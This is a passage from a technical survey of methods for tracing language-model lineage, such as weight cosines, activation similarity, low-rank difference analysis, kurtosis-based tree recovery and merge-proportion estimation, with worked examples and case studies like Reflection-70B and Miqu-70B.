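| TrFP | 100% | 0% | 0.248 | 0.887 |
| ICS | 93.9% | 0% | 0.003 | 0.933 |
| PCS | 91.7% | 0% | 0.034 | 0.906 |
| ATTNDIFF | 100% | 71.4% | 0.751 | 0.988 |
| REEF | 100% | 100% | 0.728 | 0.889 |

TrFP runs 200 prompts through a model and records how strongly each layer changes the internal vector. The study that introduced TrFP did not test AWM, and neither did Zhang, Xu and colleagues, so these studies provide no independent check of AWM's perfect score.

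PCS missed 7 of the 84 related pairs and flagged none of the 588 unrelated ones. This is much better than its 43% in the AWM comparison, mainly because the tests differ. Tang and colleagues aligned the weights, and their main test contains no structurally pruned models or mixtures of experts. They chose the threshold of 0.5 to match earlier work on activations. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.034, so a lower threshold might have caught more related pairs without flagging any unrelated ones.

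The 588 unrelated pairs come from only 21 combinations of families, so they are weaker evidence than 588 independent pairs would be. The models also range from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so many pairs differ in shape. Two unrelated models with identical architecture would be a harder test.

### Why unrelated models can have similar activations

In the table above, REEF wrongly flagged every unrelated pair. Zeng, Chen and colleagues had found the same weakness in their own unrelated pairs, where REEF's similarity averaged 0.42 among the 7B models and 0.47 among the 13B models, with many pairs above 0.80 and a few above 0.95.

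REEF runs the same prompts through two models, takes the internal vector at each prompt's last token, and compares the two sets of vectors with CKA. Tang and colleagues attribute the high scores to two causes, one of which is the bias of ordinary CKA, which becomes severe when the vectors have many more dimensions than there are prompts. They generated two unrelated sets of random vectors, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, and got a CKA of 0.976.

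A short calculation gives the same number. With d dimensions, each diagonal entry in CKA's tables of dot products is about d, while the other entries have a typical size of only √d. For n samples, the diagonals contribute about nd² to the agreement between the tables, and each table's own squared size is about nd² + n²d. The expected CKA is therefore roughly

nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n) = 8,192 / 8,392 = 0.976.

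The unbiased version, which AWM uses, gave 0.001 for the same random vectors.

Removing the bias doesn't solve the problem, though. Seven unrelated base models still had similarities between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. Training had therefore made the models' activations more alike, probably because they learned from similar text for the same task. In one case, Qwen3-1.7B was closer to Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.685, than to its own instruct version, at 0.674. (Both come from Alibaba and may share training data, but Tang and colleagues class them as unrelated.)

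PCS can still stay near zero for such models, because each training run keeps its own random arrangement of the weights.

The scores of unrelated models depend on how a team implements the method. In the study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, none of the 33 unrelated models scored above 0.5 with REEF, possibly because they averaged over all layers while Tang and colleagues used only layer 18. The results for ATTNDIFF differ just as much. Its developers measured an average of 0.16 for eight unrelated models, while Tang and colleagues measured 0.751 for theirs. An investigator therefore can't safely reuse a threshold from another study of activations without first scoring unrelated models with the same code and prompts.

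## What a score proves about descent

When an investigator reports that one model "comes from" another, the statement can mean any of four things:

- The two models have a common ancestor.
- One of them descends from the other.
- A particular one of the two came first.
- A particular model is the immediate parent, the one whose weights the developer actually started from.

A PCS near 1 is good evidence of common ancestry (counting a base model as its own ancestor). It can't show which of two models came first, because the cosine is the same in either order. *Stemma*, a small research prototype for tracing descent, rates the cosine at 50% accuracy on direction, which is chance. The tests by Zhu and colleagues have the same limit, because rejecting independence doesn't show whether one model was fine-tuned from the other or both come from a third.

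### Siblings can score as high as parent and child

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base V separately, and their changes D₁ and D₂ are at right angles to V and to each other. The product of the two resulting vectors is then ‖V‖², and dividing by their lengths gives

PCS(V + D₁, V + D₂) = PCS(V, V + D₁) × PCS(V, V + D₂).

Alpaca and Vicuna score 0.9991 and 0.9980 with LLaMA-7B, so their predicted score with each other is 0.9971. MiniGPT-4 scores 0.9970 with LLaMA-7B, its real base. A cut-off that accepts MiniGPT-4 as a child of LLaMA-7B would also accept Vicuna as a child of Alpaca.

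The same product rule holds along a line of descent. If a developer trains U from V and then W from U, and each change is perpendicular to the weights of every earlier model, the score between V and W is the score between V and U times the score between U and W. An investigator with three related models can therefore look for the middle one by checking which model's scores with the other two multiply to give the score between those two.

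Zeng and colleagues published the ICS, their score based on products of weight matrices, for every pair among LLaMA-7B and 13 of its descendants. The ICS is also a cosine, so the rule should hold approximately. Chinese-Alpaca scores 0.9744 with Chinese-LLaMA and 0.9135 with LLaMA, while Chinese-LLaMA scores 0.9357 with LLaMA. The products below come from those three scores.

| Model assumed to be in the middle | Product of its two scores | Measured score between the other two |
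|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.8548 | 0.9744 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 0.8901 | 0.9357 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 0.9117 | 0.9135 |

Only Chinese-LLaMA fits between the other two models. This agrees with the documented history, because Chinese-Alpaca is Chinese-LLaMA with further training on instructions. But the three scores would be the same if Chinese-Alpaca had been the original and LLaMA had been the final model, or if LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca had both been trained from Chinese-LLaMA.

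The rule is also accurate for ordinary siblings. It predicts an ICS of 0.9937 between Alpaca and Vicuna, and the measured value is 0.9938. The rule becomes unreliable when the models' weights have barely changed. Beaver scores 0.9997 with both LLaMA and Alpaca, which score 0.9995 with each other. These scores would place Beaver between LLaMA and Alpaca, but rounding or slightly overlapping weight changes could account for gaps of 0.0002.

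### Subtracting the base

When the base is known, comparing the changes made by training is much more informative than comparing the whole weights. Suppose a model S started from either LLaMA or Alpaca, whose weights differ from LLaMA's by 0.042 of the length of LLaMA's weight vector. If the developer started from Alpaca and added a change of 0.02 perpendicular to that difference, S would be 0.0465 from LLaMA. A developer who started from LLaMA could move the same distance in an unrelated direction. The table gives the calculated scores for both histories.

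| Comparison | S started from Alpaca | S started from LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| PCS of S with LLaMA | 0.9989 | 0.9989 |
| PCS of S with Alpaca | 0.9998 | 0.9980 |
| Cosine between the changes (S − LLaMA) and (Alpaca − LLaMA) | 0.90 | 0 |

Subtracting LLaMA's weights removes the part that all three models share and increases the difference from 0.0018 to 0.90. A high cosine between changes can still have more than one explanation. Bin Adil and Aamir found a correlation of 0.987 between the changes in two fine-tuned Mistral models. Such a pair may share an intermediate ancestor, or the developers may have trained on much the same data.

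*Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third model for comparison when the base is unknown. The weight changes from a base to two separately trained children point in nearly unrelated directions. The differences from one child to the base and to its sibling are more alike, because both include undoing that child's own training. If the two children's changes are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine is 0 when measured from the base and 0.71 when measured from either child. The method compares these angles to find the root of a family, to determine which model in a known parent-child pair is the parent, and to distinguish such pairs from siblings.

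If the third model is a sibling of the child, the right angle falls at the parent, as it should. If the third model descends from the child, the right angle falls at the child, because the child is now between the other two in the line of descent. The investigator would then get the order of parent and child backwards.

### Recovering a family tree

With more than three models, distances can show which ones are neighbours in the family tree, but not which descends from which. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) makes this point about a tree built from the similarity of models' predictions, where the direction of descent can't be determined unless the root is already known.

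Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, add a property that each model has by itself. This is the kurtosis of its weights, which measures how much of their spread comes from a few extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²,

where w is a weight and μ is the layer's average. The eight weights −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 have a kurtosis of 1. The weights −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4.

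In the team's experiments, kurtosis rose almost steadily during pretraining and fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. They suggest that broad data push more weights to extreme values and that narrow, task-specific data need fewer of them. In a family of fine-tuned models, the one with the highest kurtosis should therefore be the root. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the models into families by the distance between their weights.
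2. Within each family, compute the distance between every pair.
3. For each possible arrow from parent to child, add a penalty to the distance if the two kurtosis values are in the wrong order. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance.
4. Find the set of arrows that reaches every model from a single root at the lowest total cost. A standard algorithm, Chu–Liu/Edmonds, does this.

For LoRA models, Horwitz and colleagues replace the distance between two models' weights with the rank of their difference. A rank-8 LoRA model differs from its base by a matrix of rank at most 8, while two such models with the same base can differ by a matrix of rank up to 16.

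In tests on groups of 105 image models, each containing five families, the method got both the link and its direction right for 100% of LoRA models with varied ranks, 96% of those with equal ranks and 94% of fully fine-tuned models. In a deeper family of 121 models over five generations, accuracy was 79%. The method also reconstructed the history of five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with one wrong link, which made version 1.4 a child of 1.3 instead of a sibling.

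The method requires someone to state in advance whether each model came from broad or narrow training, because that determines how a change in kurtosis indicates which model is the parent. For Stable Diffusion, the team treated each version as broader training and reversed the rule. None of these tests used language models. A language model with continued pretraining on code could reasonably go in either category, and the wrong label would swap parent and child.

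Other single-number clues are no more reliable. According to *Stemma*, instruction training reduced the norm of Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights but increased that of SmolLM2-135M's. The order is easier to determine when an operation destroys information, since nobody can recover the original weights from a rounded or pruned copy. The prototype got the direction right for all seven pairs that involved quantization, pruning or added tokens. It gave no answer for the three pairs made by supervised fine-tuning, LoRA and continued pretraining. Ten pairs are a very small test, but the result suggests that for the most common kinds of training, an investigator will need outside evidence, such as release dates, to establish the order.

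### Reflection-70B and Origin Tracer

In September 2024 the company HyperWrite presented Reflection-70B as the world's leading open model and said it was built on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B. Users who compared the weights found that the claim about its base was wrong, and Liang and colleagues traced the model to an earlier Meta release, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The dispute was about the immediate parent, so a high score with one Llama model would not have settled it. An investigator had to compare Reflection's weights with those of both candidates and see which difference was simpler.

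Their method, Origin Tracer, looks for a difference of low rank, which LoRA leaves behind. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Feed the layer a single token. Attention then has only one position to draw on, so the result depends only on the value and output matrices. For an input x, it is h(x)WvWo + x, where h is the normalisation step.
2. Do the same with the suspect model and subtract. What remains is h(x)(WvWo − W′vW′o), where the primes mark the suspect's matrices.
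3. Repeat this for thousands of tokens, stack the results into a matrix and list its singular values from high to low. If the developer used LoRA, they drop sharply after the first few. The position of the drop gives the rank.

If LoRA changed only the value matrix, the bracket has rank at most k, the LoRA rank. If it changed the output matrix as well, the bracket is the sum of two terms of rank at most k and can have rank 2k.

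A developer who wants to hide a model's origin may have rearranged its weights, so Liang and colleagues' Origin Tracer uses only each layer's inputs and outputs. To recover the attention result in between, they search for a vector that produces the suspect's output when passed through the base's feed-forward part. This works only if the developer left the function of the feed-forward part unchanged. Origin Tracer still identified Reflection's parent after the researchers rearranged the weights in a way that disrupted a direct comparison of parameters.

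The tests covered 31 LoRA models built on Llama and Mistral bases, with ranks from 8 to 512. Every rank estimate was within five of the expected value, such as 67 for a Llama 3.1-8B model with rank 64. Every test compared a model with its true base, so the results don't give a false positive rate. The method also can't handle full fine-tuning, which produces high-rank weight differences.

### Miqu-70B

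Zhu and colleagues compared the leaked Mistral model Miqu-70B with Llama 2-70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Comparing Llama 2-70B with two other models of the same architecture, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539, as expected for unrelated models. The researchers describe the Miqu result as confirming that Mistral derived Miqu from Llama 2. The p-value shows only that the two models aren't independent. The release dates show the direction of descent, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, six months before Miqu appeared.

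The test also does not show whether anyone acted improperly. Meta had published Llama 2's weights for others to build on, so both companies could truthfully say that the leaked file contained their work.

### Merged models

Developers can combine several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. EvoLLM-JP-7B is a weighted combination of three models, all descended from Mistral-7B. Zhang and colleagues measured its PCS with each of the three.

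| Parent of EvoLLM-JP-7B | PCS | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa-gamma-7B | 0.9992 | 0.9992 |
| WizardMath-7B-1.1 | 0.9990 | 0.9988 |
| Abel-7B-002 | 0.9989 | 0.9988 |

They count this as a success because the merged model scores high with all three parents. But other models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B would probably score nearly as high. For example, suppose four fine-tuned models each differ from the base by 6% of the norm of its weights, in unrelated directions. An equal average of three of them would score 0.9988 with each parent and 0.9976 with the fourth model, which wasn't part of the merge.

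By the same calculation, the merged model scores 0.9994 with the original base, higher than with any of its parents, because averaging keeps what the parents share and partly cancels what each one learned separately. An investigator who picked the highest score would therefore name the original base instead of a parent. *Stemma* recorded this in a real merge, which was 0.00068 from the root, while its two parents were 0.00082 and 0.00161 from it.

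#### Reading the proportions

Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the base model's weights before working out how much of each parent went into a merged model. In an example with two weights, the base is (10, 10), the parents are (11, 10) and (10, 12), and the merged model is (10.6, 10.8). The merged model's cosines with the parents are 0.998 and 0.997, which are no help in finding the proportions. After subtraction, the parents' changes are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the merged model's change is (0.6, 0.8). The only combination that fits is 0.6 of the first parent and 0.4 of the second.

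With real models no combination fits exactly, so modelDNA finds the proportions that leave the smallest squared error, with the condition that they add up to one. It uses the same sampled weights as its other comparisons. Three models with published recipes served as a check:

- Monarch-7B combines three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.
- NeuralPipe-7B mixes two models in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The estimates followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the feed-forward ones.
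- AlphaMonarch-7B is a further-trained Monarch-7B and not itself a merge of the candidates. Given Monarch and two decoys, the program assigned all the weight to Monarch.

The program nevertheless did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge. It certifies a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error that the best single parent leaves, and here the mixture removed 22%. An ordinary sibling can reach about 25% by chance, so a threshold low enough to include Monarch-7B would also label some ordinary fine-tuned models as merges.

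The proportions are meaningful only if the list of candidates is complete. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out AlphaMonarch's parent and listed its grandparents instead, the program gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. That share reflected ancestry inherited through the missing parent, and nobody had mixed the models in that proportion.

### Models that learn from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's answers or its probabilities for the next token. Distillation itself copies no weights, so a student that started from its own random weights should have a PCS near 0 with its teacher, however well it imitates the teacher.

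FuseLLM-7B's developers started from Llama-2-7B and trained it by distillation on the combined predictions of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Zhang and colleagues measured a PCS for FuseLLM of 0.9997 with Llama-2, 0.0194 with OpenLLaMA and 0.0000 with MPT. They treat all three as source models, so they count the two low scores as failures to identify a source. But FuseLLM is independent of OpenLLaMA and MPT by Zhu and colleagues' definition, which depends only on the random starting weights.

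Each definition suits a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues want to protect developers' intellectual property. Through distillation, which means training on another model's answers, a competitor can obtain much of what that model's developer paid for without touching the weights. Some providers forbid this in their terms of use, and a test that ignores distillation would miss the violation. Zhu and colleagues want a hypothesis that they can reject with an exact p-value. Two models' random starting weights are either separate or not, but influence through text has no clear boundary, because many models learn from web pages that contain other models' writing.

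People who catalogue models usually define descent by weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) told its annotators to count a model as derived if its developer took another model's weights and then trained, quantized or merged them. Using the same architecture or code did not count. FuseLLM has one parent by this definition, which PCS identified correctly.

Zhang and colleagues report that their own method, REEF, does detect the other two sources, with activation similarities of 0.6713 for OpenLLaMA and 0.6200 for MPT. Those scores are weak evidence of distillation, however. Llama-2 never learned from OpenLLaMA, yet it would have scored about the same with OpenLLaMA as FuseLLM did. REEF's measure is a cosine, so FuseLLM's similarity of 0.9996 with Llama-2 puts those two models within 1.6 degrees of each other. FuseLLM is 47.8 degrees from OpenLLaMA, so Llama-2 must be between 46.2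 and 49.5 degrees from OpenLLaMA, a similarity of 0.65 to 0.69. This assumes that the team used the same prompts and layer for each comparison.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) defines lineage still more broadly. It treats models of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, as more closely related than independent models but less closely related than models with a common base. To detect this relationship, Chen and colleagues measure the length of each weight matrix, plot it across the layers and correlate the two models' curves. AWM, which compares realigned attention matrices, gave many same-series pairs scores as low as those of independent models. Those low scores are correct if the question is whether a developer reused weights, although Chen and colleagues count them as a weakness.

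### Models with private weights

All these comparisons need both sets of weights. For private weights, HuRef proposes that developers publish a picture calculated from them, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation was done correctly.

A small neural network compresses the six matrix products behind the ICS to 512 numbers, which an image generator turns into a picture of a dog. Zeng and colleagues trained the network only on products of random matrices, so they needed no real models. They trained it to give similar outputs for a matrix and a slightly altered copy, and dissimilar outputs for a matrix and a newly generated one.

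The proof ties the picture to a commitment, a public value that the developer calculates from the weights and a secret random number. The developer can't find a second set of weights that matches the same commitment. The proof shows that the six products come from the last two layers of the committed weights and that the picture comes from those products. A separate proof can show the exact ICS between the private model and a public one, which avoids the mistakes people make when they compare pictures.

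A dishonest developer could commit to one model and serve another to customers. Zeng and colleagues propose letting customers demand a further proof that a particular answer came from the committed weights. A developer that had served a different model couldn't produce that proof.

Even with valid proofs, a low score wouldn't establish that a model is independent. A developer could apply the output-preserving changes that defeat ICS, commit to the altered copy and truthfully prove that it scores low. A high score would be hard to dismiss. A dated commitment could help establish which model came first by showing that the developer had those weights by then.

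Companies can use the tools now available only on weights they can download. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which is free and open source, first compares two models' configuration files. If these don't settle the question, it combines five measurements of the weights into a score between 0 and 1. One is a direct cosine over a sample of corresponding layers, and others compare the embeddings and normalisation gains. The kit can compare two chosen models or search about 150 base models for a model's closest relatives. The score excludes vocabulary similarity because independent models, such as StableLM and Pythia, can use the same vocabulary.

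Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs with a threshold of 0.70, and the kit misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model to 4 layers of half the width or rebuilding the whole vocabulary. They appear to be related pairs that the kit missed, which would mean it made no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs. The actual false positive rate could still be as high as 5.2% at 95% confidence, even if the pairs were independent.

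A match means that the two models share an origin, but the user has to find out separately which came first. Cisco names Cursor's Composer 2 among the cases that show why companies need a tool like its kit, although the kit could not have examined that model without its weights.
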